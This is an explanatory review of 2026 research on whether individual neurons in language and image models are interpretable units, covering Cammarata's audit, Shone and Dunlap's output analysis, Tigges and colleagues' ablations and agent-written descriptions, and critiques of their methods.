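In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay arguing that neurons were suitable units all along. He had helped spread the opposite view as an author of *Zoom In* and founder of the OpenAI project that gave neurons such low scores in 2023. He now thinks that ordinary and mostly fixable problems made the early networks look tangled. If so, researchers can skip the untangling and have AI agents run experiments on a network's own neurons. He calls this a "working hypothesis".

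A month later, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, as well as what makes it fire.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata counts neuron poles, the two signs that a neuron's activation can have. An activation can't have both signs on the same token, so it is reasonable to describe the poles separately. His preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, applied to all of its roughly 3.3 million poles, come out like this:

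| What the pole does | Share of poles | Number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% | 2.9 million |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | 230,000 |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% | 66,000–131,000 |

The figures would be lower for whole neurons. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how often the poles without one belong to the same neuron. A neuron with one main job at each pole still has two jobs if its poles do different things.

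The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation an auditor still counts, as with the Titanic neuron. Another neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. An auditor also has to decide whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. Cammarata doesn't think these decisions matter much, and says he kept a number in the essay because early reviewers wanted one.

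Two careful auditors could label every pole in the model and still report different percentages because they used different cut-offs, so a bigger sample wouldn't settle the matter. It would help more to fix the rules in advance and apply them to neurons that Goodfire hadn't picked. inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of the 90% claim in late November 2026.

### Retraining an image network

The best evidence in the essay is about InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first described superposition. When they first studied its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the retrained network are easily interpretable.

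The retrained network learned from the same pictures and had no more capacity than the original, so if a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, they should have remained. Cammarata concludes that the old architecture had made the later layers overflow, and that weak interpretability tools made these layers look even worse than they were.

A defender of superposition could answer that an overflowing layer has too few neurons for its work, whatever the cause. A better architecture might have relieved the shortage without adding neurons. In his other experiment, Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes arbitrary mixing, the smallest versions should have shown a lot of it. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger versions it split into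 several, each for a specific kind.

A network that runs short of neurons has at least two options. It can keep fine distinctions by storing them in overlapping directions, as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues did when features were sparse, or it can drop them. According to Cammarata, image networks drop them. That helps people who label neurons, because a neuron for "car" is as easy to understand as one for "convertible".

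It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into about a thousand categories, and its last layer feeds almost directly into that decision, so we would expect neurons there to line up with nameable objects. A language model has to handle almost any topic, and it can't answer questions about each of two people if it merges them into one broad category.

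*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a contrary result on AlexNet, an image network older than InceptionV1. It compares explanations based on neurons with explanations based on principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The principal components reflected the network's function more fully, and people found them easier to understand. Cammarata could blame this older architecture too, but the result at least shows that a network's own neurons aren't always the best units for explaining it.

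### The car among the dogs

Cammarata also rejects his and Chris Olah's earlier interpretation of the circuit that made many people believe in superposition. They thought the network had stored "car" among dog neurons for later layers to recover.

A network can recover a feature spread across several neurons only if a later neuron combines their activations. Suppose a car adds 0.5 to each of four dog neurons that rarely fire together for any one dog. A later neuron with similar positive weights from all four could detect the car by adding them up and firing only if the total is near 2. Without such a neuron, the car still changes the activations of the dog neurons, but the network isn't using them to store information about the car.

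Cammarata now says nothing in InceptionV1 uses that combination. He thinks the connections from the car detector to the dog neurons reflect ordinary generalisation and composition. He says this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another with the right shape.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. This is easy to test, because a V-shape detector should also respond to other Vs, such as a drawing of one at the right size and angle, and should respond less to cats and cars when the V is covered.

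If Cammarata is right about both cases, the field no longer has its best-known examples of superposition in a real network. That doesn't affect the general argument from the toy models, and language models still contain facts about people too obscure to each have their own neuron. Anyone who thinks each neuron has one job needs to explain, without superposition, where those facts are stored.

### How a neuron picks up extra meanings

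Many neurons still respond to things that don't obviously belong together. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects, and can then learn to detect things related to those.

In a language model he followed, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", the phrase "diy" stands for, even though that phrase doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow as it happens, but someone who looked only at the finished neuron would find it responding to a pair of letters and to a phrase about home improvement, and might reasonably call it polysemantic.

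The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on. He hadn't watched neurons grow at the time, but he has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They too were growing into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

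Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which features share a neuron. In superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together and so don't interfere, whatever they mean. A network retrained from a different random start could pair them differently. In recursive generalization, each new feature resembles something the neuron already responds to, so knowing the neuron's main job should help a person or a machine guess its other jobs when describing it.

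Almost any two concepts can be linked with enough steps. If every concept has 30 close neighbours, up to 27,000 concepts can be reached in three steps. An interpreter who already knows that a neuron responds to both cats and cars can probably think of a connection between them, so a plausible chain made up afterwards is weak evidence that the neuron has one job.

Watching a neuron during training is better, because the steps have to appear in the right order. A stricter test would be to predict a neuron's next offshoots in a half-trained network and check whether the predictions are more accurate than guesses made for a different neuron. Judges could also try to tell the real pairs of meanings from random ones.

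Recursive generalization doesn't make every neuron easy to describe either. "Responds to 'iy', 'diy' and 'do it yourself'" is a short description, but a neuron that responds to ten related patterns would need a long list or a vaguer label that predicts its activity less well. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the output

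Shone and Dunlap start from three observations that led researchers to abandon neurons:

- A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs.
- The way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer.
- Facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

A neuron can fire on unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does for the fourth Gospel and a password cracker, but it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare a neuron to a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, except that the context determines when the model adds the neuron's vector.

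The "John" neuron is easier to describe by its output than by its inputs. It responds to text about both a Gospel and a password cracker, which seem unrelated, but in each case its output makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens, a tool that translates an internal vector into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

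Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. To see why this matters for superposition, suppose one neuron writes "car" and "dog", another writes "car" and "tea", and a third writes "car" and "Tuesday". When all three fire with a strength of 1, the residual stream gains 3 units of "car" and 1 unit of each of the others, so later layers can recover "car" by ignoring anything below 2. In this scheme, every neuron writes two unrelated concepts each time it fires. If models stored most of their concepts this way, Shone and Dunlap should have found such cases far more often.

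The result is weaker evidence against milder forms of superposition. In the toy models, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and minor features with small ones. Such a neuron would appear to write a single concept, but its small contributions could still matter when hundreds of neurons fire together. The J-lens also has limits. A neuron that marks a passage as sarcastic may not promote any particular word, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that noise from some tokens can spoil the average used to compute the J-lens.

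### The same vector in different layers

A vector that layer 10 writes to the residual stream stays there, so layer 30 receives the same numbers unless something cancels them. But the numbers could mean something else by then. A certain direction might represent "the text is about a king" in the middle layers and "the next word has a capital letter" in the last layers. Several groups had found that representations do seem to drift this way. If they drift a lot, a researcher needs a new dictionary for each layer and can't easily tell how a neuron in one layer relates to a neuron twenty layers later.

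Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so one dictionary could in principle cover most of the model. This may be compatible with the earlier findings, because every layer adds to the stream. The stream as a whole can therefore look very different at layer 30 than at layer 10, even if each direction in it keeps the same meaning. But a machine that interpreted neurons with a single dictionary would make mistakes wherever a neuron's output changed meaning between layers.

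### Facts in many neurons

The remaining observation, that facts are spread across neurons, turned out to be true, but Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. As a hypothetical example, a model might recall who wrote the fourth Gospel using neurons for the New Testament, apostles, authorship and "John". No single neuron stores the fact, but a person could see why each one was involved.

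This suggests that a model might store what it knows about an obscure person in a combination of neurons that it also uses for other people, instead of using a separate neuron for each person. The combination wouldn't be arbitrary, because each neuron would stand for a concept that describes the person. There are about 10^23 ways to choose ten neurons out of a thousand, so a modest number of shared concepts can distinguish far more people than have ever lived.

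Finding neurons related to a fact is less reassuring if the relation is loose. A neuron for religion is related to a fact about the fourth Gospel, but also to thousands of other facts. If most of the neurons are related only this broadly, reading them would reveal that the topic was Christianity, but not which answer the model was about to give or whether that answer was right. Even neurons with one clear job are little help in removing a dangerous fact from a model if the fact depends on dozens of them and each is also useful for other things.

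### Whether the two studies measure the same thing

Cammarata's 90% and Shone and Dunlap's 1% measure different things, so they are not two independent measurements of how clean neurons are. Cammarata estimates the share of poles that respond to things amounting to one main job, while Shone and Dunlap report the share of sampled cases in which the neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at the same time.

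A neuron can pass either test and fail the other. In the table below, the "John" neuron is real and the others are invented:

| Fires on | Raises the score of | One job, judged by inputs | One job, judged by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | "oven" | Yes | Yes |
| The fourth Gospel and a password cracker | "John" | No | Yes |
| Paris | "France" and "Hilton" | Yes | Arguably not |
| Chess and cheese | "knight" and "cheddar" | No | No |

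*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers often confuse different meanings of "monosemantic." They have called a unit monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split any further. A unit can meet one of these criteria but not another, and much of the apparent disagreement in the field goes away once people say which they mean.

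The two studies overlap more than they appear to in the table. Cammarata explained some of the Titanic neuron's apparent extra jobs by pointing to the next word, "boat", which is a judgement about output. An auditor who considers the next word would probably also accept "John" as one job. Tigges and colleagues go further and judge a neuron mainly by its role in circuits.

Both studies found that neurons which look like arbitrary mixtures often look that way because the observer recorded the wrong thing. This makes the very low scores of 2023 hard to trust. But 90% may be too high, since a method that is good at finding hidden connections may also find some that aren't there.

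### How other researchers replied

One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year, according to *Media Monitor*. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

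Specialists were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but told MIT Technology Review that it didn't significantly change the big picture. Chris Potts said that it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton worried that it would give the public an unrealistic idea of how much researchers understand.

The main conclusion was not entirely new, which partly explains this reception. Arora and colleagues, working with the research lab Transluce, had already traced sparse circuits through neurons. inneratom-ai credits Transluce with showing in November 2025 that such circuits can be both sparse and faithful. Cammarata's own contribution is mostly the retrained image networks and the explanation of why neurons had looked so bad. Readers who had already accepted the Transluce results had less reason to be surprised.

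Another objection is that superposition isn't the only obstacle. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes several other ways a neuron can be polysemantic. A network might have fewer features than neurons and represent them in perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the small network whose axes were rotated by 20 degrees. It might also represent a feature nonlinearly. So even a complete refutation of superposition wouldn't show that neurons are the right units. The audit has to establish that separately, and its argument for this is the less careful half of the essay.

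Clean neurons also haven't been enough to explain complicated behaviour. A researcher might know that a model used neurons for apostles, authorship and "John" without knowing how it weighed them against the neurons favouring "Luke". Cammarata accepts that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The first premise of the argument for automation, that a network divides into understandable pieces, could therefore be true without the last, that explanations of the pieces add up. The essay is almost entirely about the first premise.

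Finally, a neuron's job may depend on the texts in which researchers look for it. Work from 2021, cited by Shone and Dunlap, found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks Goodfire which texts it used, because people want interpretability most for situations nobody anticipated. testingthewaters suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings known to make models malfunction, and puzzles whose rules the model must infer from the prompt, and proposes that an explanation should let us predict more about what the model will do than we could from reading the prompt.

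The concern is reasonable even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata thinks. Suppose a neuron has a second job that comes up about once every 50 million tokens. Someone who collects examples from 20 million tokens, as one public tool does, has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. They would record the neuron as having one job, and for nearly all purposes that would be correct. But a model that behaves badly only on rare inputs might be using the second job.

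## How many neurons matter at once, and how well descriptions predict them

Even if most neurons have a single function, explaining a prediction requires knowing how many neurons contributed to it. If hundreds of thousands did, reading their descriptions one by one would be impractical. The descriptions must also be precise enough to predict when a neuron fires. "Something to do with geography" may be true of a neuron but too vague to do that.

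Tigges and colleagues investigated both problems in the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its roughly 35 billion parameters on each token.

### Switching off the weak activations

In each layer, the router sends each token to a few experts, which together have 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. Doing this in every layer raised the loss by only 2.9%.

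The 320 neurons differ from token to token, so this doesn't mean the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. A neuron for Colorado might be weak on nearly every token but among the strongest when the text mentions Denver.

Thousands of weak activations might matter so little because their contributions mostly cancel. Suppose each strong neuron has an activation of 1 and each weak one 0.05, and their output vectors all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. The 320 strong neurons then add a vector of length about √320, or 18, to the residual stream, while the 3,776 weak ones add one of length about 0.05 × √3,776, or 3. If the weak neurons' output vectors all pointed the same way, they would add a vector of length about 189, and zeroing them would probably ruin the model. The small rise in loss suggests the real model is closer to the case of unrelated directions.

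Tigges and colleagues also found that a neuron has most of its effect on later layers when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Describing only those extremes would therefore cover most of what the neuron does. For a neuron that responds to a rare subject, such as the Titanic, the extremes would still include many weak activations, because the top 3% of a 10-billion-token corpus is 300 million tokens.

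### What a small rise in loss means

If the model's loss were 2.0, a 2.9% rise would bring it to 2.058. The model would then typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability, which seems harmless.

As with the SAE for GPT-4, the computing power needed to train a model with the higher loss is more revealing than the increase in loss itself. Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of 2024 into a single layer usually left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

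To apply this to the neuron result, suppose that 1.7 of the loss of 2.0 is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose also that the remaining 0.3 shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is the computing power used in training. These numbers are made up, though the exponent is close to published estimates. The ablation raises the avoidable part from 0.3 to 0.358, so the equivalent computing power is

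(0.3 / 0.358)^(1/0.15) ≈ 0.31

of the original. In this example, the ablated model predicts text about as well as one trained with a third of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied to Bushnaq that the right curve is usually hard to find, so nobody should take the 31% literally. It is still a much better result than Bushnaq reported for SAEs, especially since Tigges and colleagues ablated neurons in every layer at once. But they had an easier task in one respect, because the neurons they kept had exactly their original activations, while an SAE has to reconstruct everything.

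The average loss also doesn't show which abilities suffer. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* reports an experiment on pre-activations, the numbers that go into a neuron's activation function. Zeroing only the negative ones in a small, specially chosen set of neurons severely damaged performance on grammar tests. Doing the same to many more of the other neurons, until the average loss was equally high, left grammar largely intact but did more damage on other benchmarks.

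Negative pre-activations tend to produce weak activations. In a SwiGLU neuron, Swish never goes below about −0.28, so the activation is small whenever the gate value is negative, unless the input value is very large. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations will therefore remove most of those with negative gate values. Tigges and colleagues examined restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which both values are negative, as in the clearest examples for the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B. This suggests that removing them had weakened the model's reasoning somewhat.

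### The same test on 23 models

To see how the number of important neurons changes with model size, inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token. inneratom-ai fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit.

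Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons still rose, because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
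| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The families cover different ranges of size, so the last column doesn't show which one scales best. In all of them, too many neurons matter at once for a person to read a description of each. At ten words per neuron, the descriptions for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take 2.9 million words, about as many as in 30 novels.

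The true minimum could be much lower, because a neuron's activation is only a rough guide to its importance. A neuron can fire strongly but write a short vector, or write one that later layers ignore. If researchers ranked neurons by their effect on the output, they might need fewer of them to stay within the same error limit. Replacing the other neurons' activations with their averages might also do less damage than setting them to zero.

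The budget also gets smaller as models improve. If a small model has a loss of 3.5 and a large one 2.2, a budget of 2.9% lets the loss rise by 0.10 in the small model but only 0.064 in the large one. This could explain some of the increase in the number of neurons. On Bushnaq's view, though, the smaller budget is appropriate, because the same rise in loss is more serious in a better model.

People rarely want to explain everything about a prediction, and they may need far fewer neurons to explain one aspect of it. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar task. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a 20-hour exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B, gives a similar figure for a dense model. Its neurons were active above a threshold on 10–25% of tokens, and most looked uninterpretable. To find the ones that mattered for a choice between two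 answers, the study compared two similar prompts and estimated each neuron's effect as

effect ≈ difference in activation × gradient,

where the gradient is how much the gap between the answers' scores changes per unit of activation. Changing the top 100 of the model's 239,616 neurons moved the gap by 11.06 and reversed the prediction, while changing 100 random neurons moved it by 0.05. In another experiment, changing a single neuron raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4% on a prompt where the model would otherwise answer "Austin".

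These counts are compatible with inneratom-ai's. A hundred neurons might determine which capital city the model names, while many thousands of others establish that the text is in English, that a place name comes next and that it needs a capital letter. The loss depends on all of them. A researcher who asks only about the choice of city can ignore most of the others, as long as those neurons do the same thing for both answers. However, the study tested only a few kinds of prompt, and in the version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions, changing the neurons it selected shifted the scores but didn't stop the model from refusing.

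### The effect of using experts

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs a "shared expert" on every token, in addition to the experts its router chooses. Tigges and colleagues did not test the shared expert's neurons. Their 92.2% figure is correct for the neurons they tested, but it does not show that the model needs only 7.8% of its active neurons.

With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. This implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons in each layer, because 820 out of 4,600 is about 18%. But the model doesn't need to keep all 500. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model stayed within the budget with 12% of them, or about 550 per layer. The 12% is the fairest figure to compare with the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model, and it still makes Goodfire's model unusually sparse.

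A second complication is that each expert receives only some of the tokens. If a router sends an expert only computer code, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in code, even if it would respond just as strongly to poetry. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them.

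To test whether the router's choices were special, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's grouping, so much of their apparent selectivity seems to come from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and cautions against assuming the same result there.

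Goodfire could reasonably answer that the router is part of the model. If the router never sends poetry to a neuron, nobody needs to know how that neuron would respond to poetry, and a description that covers only code is good enough. This is a fair defence of the descriptions of this model, but it doesn't apply to dense models, which have no router.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) provides independent evidence that expert neurons are easier to interpret. It compared experts with dense MLP blocks by k-sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept using only a few neurons. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the gap was wider in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time. This fits Elhage and colleagues' prediction, which Cammarata's rough audits had not supported. The result is good news for interpretability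 because many of the largest models now use experts, but it also makes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a poor guide to dense models.

### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

A neuron can be among the strongest for different reasons on different tokens. Tigges and colleagues tried to separate these reasons by tracing which earlier neurons drove each firing and how later neurons used its output. They then grouped firings for which these circuits were similar, and they call each group a mode.

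The method assigns two passages to the same mode if they activate a neuron through the same earlier neurons and later neurons use the result in the same way, even if the passages are about different subjects. Two passages containing the same word can belong to different modes if the network uses the word differently in each.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. The others had a small number of modes that the method could identify. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare Tornado mode. The two words have little connection in meaning, but both end in "-ado", so the neuron may help complete the spelling, though this is only a guess. If it is right, the two modes have much the same output, as with the "John" neuron, but different earlier neurons would drive them.

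Suppose 990 of this neuron's 1,000 strongest firings are for Colorado and ten are for tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would be right 99% of the time, but someone studying how the model writes about storms would miss the neuron. Later layers would also need other information to distinguish the two meanings when the neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues also traced two circuits to study how the model resolves this kind of ambiguity.

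Like the number of jobs, the number of modes depends partly on how similar two circuits have to be to count as the same. The method also describes a neuron through its neighbours, which may have several modes themselves. It is still better than judging by subject matter alone, because researchers can ablate the neurons that are supposed to distinguish two firings and test whether the firings have different causes and effects.

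Dense models may have more neurons that are hard to sort this way. *DUNE* (2026) describes a method for splitting neurons into subunits and applies it to three neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model. In inneratom-ai's test of the Gemma 3 family, this size needed the largest share of its neurons. One of the three neurons responded to web-page styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method split them into 24, 19 and 24 subunits, some with clear subjects such as music releases or sports scores. The three neurons were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common such mixtures are, and nobody has compared these subunits with Goodfire's modes.

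### Random directions for comparison

Finding a few understandable modes in a neuron would be less impressive if the same method found them everywhere. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and used standard statistics to find apparent responses in its brain. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has the same problem, because several common methods, including SAEs and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative.

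Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the neurons in a layer. If random directions had equally few modes that were just as easy to describe, the success with neurons would reflect the method, or language in general, more than the neurons themselves. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are "atomic units of computation".

A random direction is a weak baseline, though. With 320 strong neurons active on a token, the value along it is the sum of 320 small and mostly unrelated contributions, so we would expect it to be hard to interpret even if neurons were only moderately interpretable. If neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, that is good evidence that the neurons' own axes are special, as Olah expected, but it doesn't show that neurons are the best units available. To show that, researchers would have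 to compare them with SAE features or with small groups of neurons that work together.

Comparing neurons with random directions can show only whether neurons are better than other directions in the same trained model. It can't replace a test on a random network, like the one Heap and colleagues ran on SAEs.

### Descriptions written by agents

AI agents wrote the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues gave to their judge model, after running experiments on each neuron.

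The judge detected when a neuron fires with 95% accuracy, but the test was easy because the passages used for comparison were random text. If a neuron fires only on Colorado, for example, the overly broad description "American states" will still let the judge recognise every passage about Colorado. If one random passage in 20 mentions some American state, the judge will wrongly predict that the neuron fires on 5% of the random passages. With equal numbers of both kinds of passage, it will score 97.5%, which is higher than the average Tigges and colleagues report. A harder test would include passages about Utah or Wyoming, which the judge would get wrong without a more precise description.

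The 95% accuracy would also be much less useful for finding the passages in ordinary text where a rarely active neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it does and 95% of those where it doesn't. The judge will find 95 of the 100 but will also wrongly select 4,995 others, so the neuron will fire strongly in fewer than 2% of the selected passages.

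Results from other models are lower, though the tests differ. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model designed to use few neurons at a time. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of its neurons, chosen at random, using the examples that activated each one most strongly. It then used each description to sort ten passages where the neuron was active from ten where it was inactive, and was right 86.6% of the time. This was 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary model scored about 61%. Guessing would score 50%.

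Goodfire's model may have cleaner neurons than that small dense model. But Goodfire's agents could also run experiments, while GPT-4o-mini only read examples, and the *Sparse Transformer* test included some weaker activations. Running both sets of tests on both models would show how much each difference matters. A neuron can also score high without having a single role. The neuron that *DUNE* describes as responding to both mathematical notation and everyday prose scored 0.93 on a similar automated test.

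In the simulation test, the judge's token-by-token estimates replaced the activations of an ablated neuron. The 73% that Tigges and colleagues report is a share of the damage that could have been repaired, not of all the damage:

recovery = damage repaired by the estimates / damage that could be repaired

An example with invented numbers shows how this works:

| Version of the model | Loss | Damage repaired |
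|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0000 | – |
| Neuron ablated | 2.0100 | 0 |
| Best possible repair | 2.0020 | 0.0080 |
| Judge's estimates | 2.0042 | 0.0058 |

The recovery is 0.0058 / 0.0080, or 73%. But ablating the neuron did 0.0100 of damage in this example, so the estimates repaired only 58% of the total damage. The gap between these two percentages depends on the size of the ceiling.

Tigges and colleagues also measured the recovery only where activations were high, which is where the neuron matters most. But a substitute for the neuron would have to work on all text, including most tokens, where the neuron should do almost nothing. If the judge wrongly predicted a strong activation on even a small fraction of those tokens, the substitute would add the neuron's output vector where it doesn't belong, and the damage could outweigh the recovery. Replacing many neurons at once would be harder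 still, because errors in earlier layers would affect the inputs to later ones.

The judge also used the descriptions to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The judge couldn't have done this by recognising passages like those the agents had seen, so the descriptions must have captured something that causes the neurons to fire. But the test requires only one good way to activate a neuron. A judge given a description that left out the Tornado mode could still do very well by writing a paragraph full of references to Colorado.

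All these tests favour neurons whose activity someone can predict by reading the text. A neuron that fires on the word "Colorado" is easy for a judge to predict. If a neuron fires when the model internally classifies its user as lying, the judge would have to classify the user the same way from the same text, and might fail even with a perfect description. A low simulation score therefore wouldn't show that the description was wrong. Such neurons are among the ones people most want to find.

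### Which texts the results depend on

Every figure so far is an average over a collection of text, which is why testingthewaters asked Goodfire about its dataset. testingthewaters praised the work and expected at least some of it to carry over to leading labs' models, but wanted to see it tested on unfamiliar text.

One proposed test uses a randomly generated system with hidden states and its own rules. The model is given a list of observations from the system and has to predict the next one. No neuron description written from ordinary web pages could mention those rules, because they didn't exist until the researcher generated them. The relevant neurons might be labeled, for example, "lists of numbers", which would be accurate but wouldn't explain how the model inferred the pattern.

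Unusual text could affect the two halves of Goodfire's case differently. A model might need many more neurons to solve a new puzzle than to continue a news article, even if each neuron's description remained correct. Or it might use the same number of neurons, but in modes that never appeared in the original examples. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by repeating the ablation and description tests separately on each kind of unusual text. inneratom-ai has started by testing longer text, and invited Goodfire in particular to point out mistakes. Neither inneratom-ai's post nor the one by testingthewaters drew any comments on LessWrong at first.

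## Explaining a whole behaviour from its parts

Premise 5, that explanations of the pieces add up, depends on the connections between neurons. Even with an accurate description of every neuron in Qwen3-32B, researchers wouldn't know how the model gets from a question to an answer, because that depends on how the neurons affect one another. *Curve Detectors*, an early article on InceptionV1, argues that complete reverse engineering would become possible if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between them also formed meaningful circuits.

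### Counting the connections

The 1,638,400 neurons in Qwen3-32B form about 1.34 trillion pairs. Neurons in the same layer can't feed each other, but that rules out less than 2% of the pairs. At one second per pair, a person would need about 42,000 years to look at the rest. This is an undercount because attention heads can also carry one neuron's output to another neuron at a later token.

Researchers can't dismiss a connection just because it is weak. The direct connection between two neurons depends on how much the vector one writes overlaps with the vectors the other reads. Small chance overlaps add up, as they do in superposition. If 10,000 earlier neurons each fire with a strength of 1 into a residual stream of 5,000 numbers, their chance overlaps add up to about 1.4, which is more than the 1 that a single perfectly aligned neuron would contribute. To find out whether the weak connections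 matter together, researchers have to remove them and see what changes.

People can therefore explain the whole only if most connections don't matter for any given behaviour, or if they can treat groups of neurons as larger units. Some evidence from image networks suggests that few connections matter. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that a typical circuit for one category needed only 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. However, 5% of the pairs in Qwen3-32B would still be 66 billion. The pruned circuits often did better than the full network, typically peaking at 188% of its score with 13% of the connections left. A circuit that outperforms the network can't be a complete account of how the network performs the task.

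### Replacing the curve detectors

One way to test whether explanations of a network's parts together explain a whole behaviour is to rebuild the behaviour from them. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out in *Curve Circuits* (2021) how InceptionV1 builds curve detectors from simpler detectors for lines and edges. They then wrote a small program that used this explanation to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The resulting curve detectors responded to drawn curves of many sizes and angles much as InceptionV1's did.

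In a preliminary experiment, setting the natural curve detectors to zero cut the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and the hand-written substitute recovered half of that loss. This is a stronger test of the researchers' understanding than a set of labels would be, because a mistake about how edges combine into lines would have carried through to the curves.

In *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, Paul Christiano called this result probably the most exciting part of the research on InceptionV1's circuits, because it applied the replacement test he favours. But he cautioned that the sample was small enough for the effect to be noise, although he doubted that all of it was. He added that curve detectors might be among the easiest circuits to understand, and that replacing even one random neuron could be much harder.

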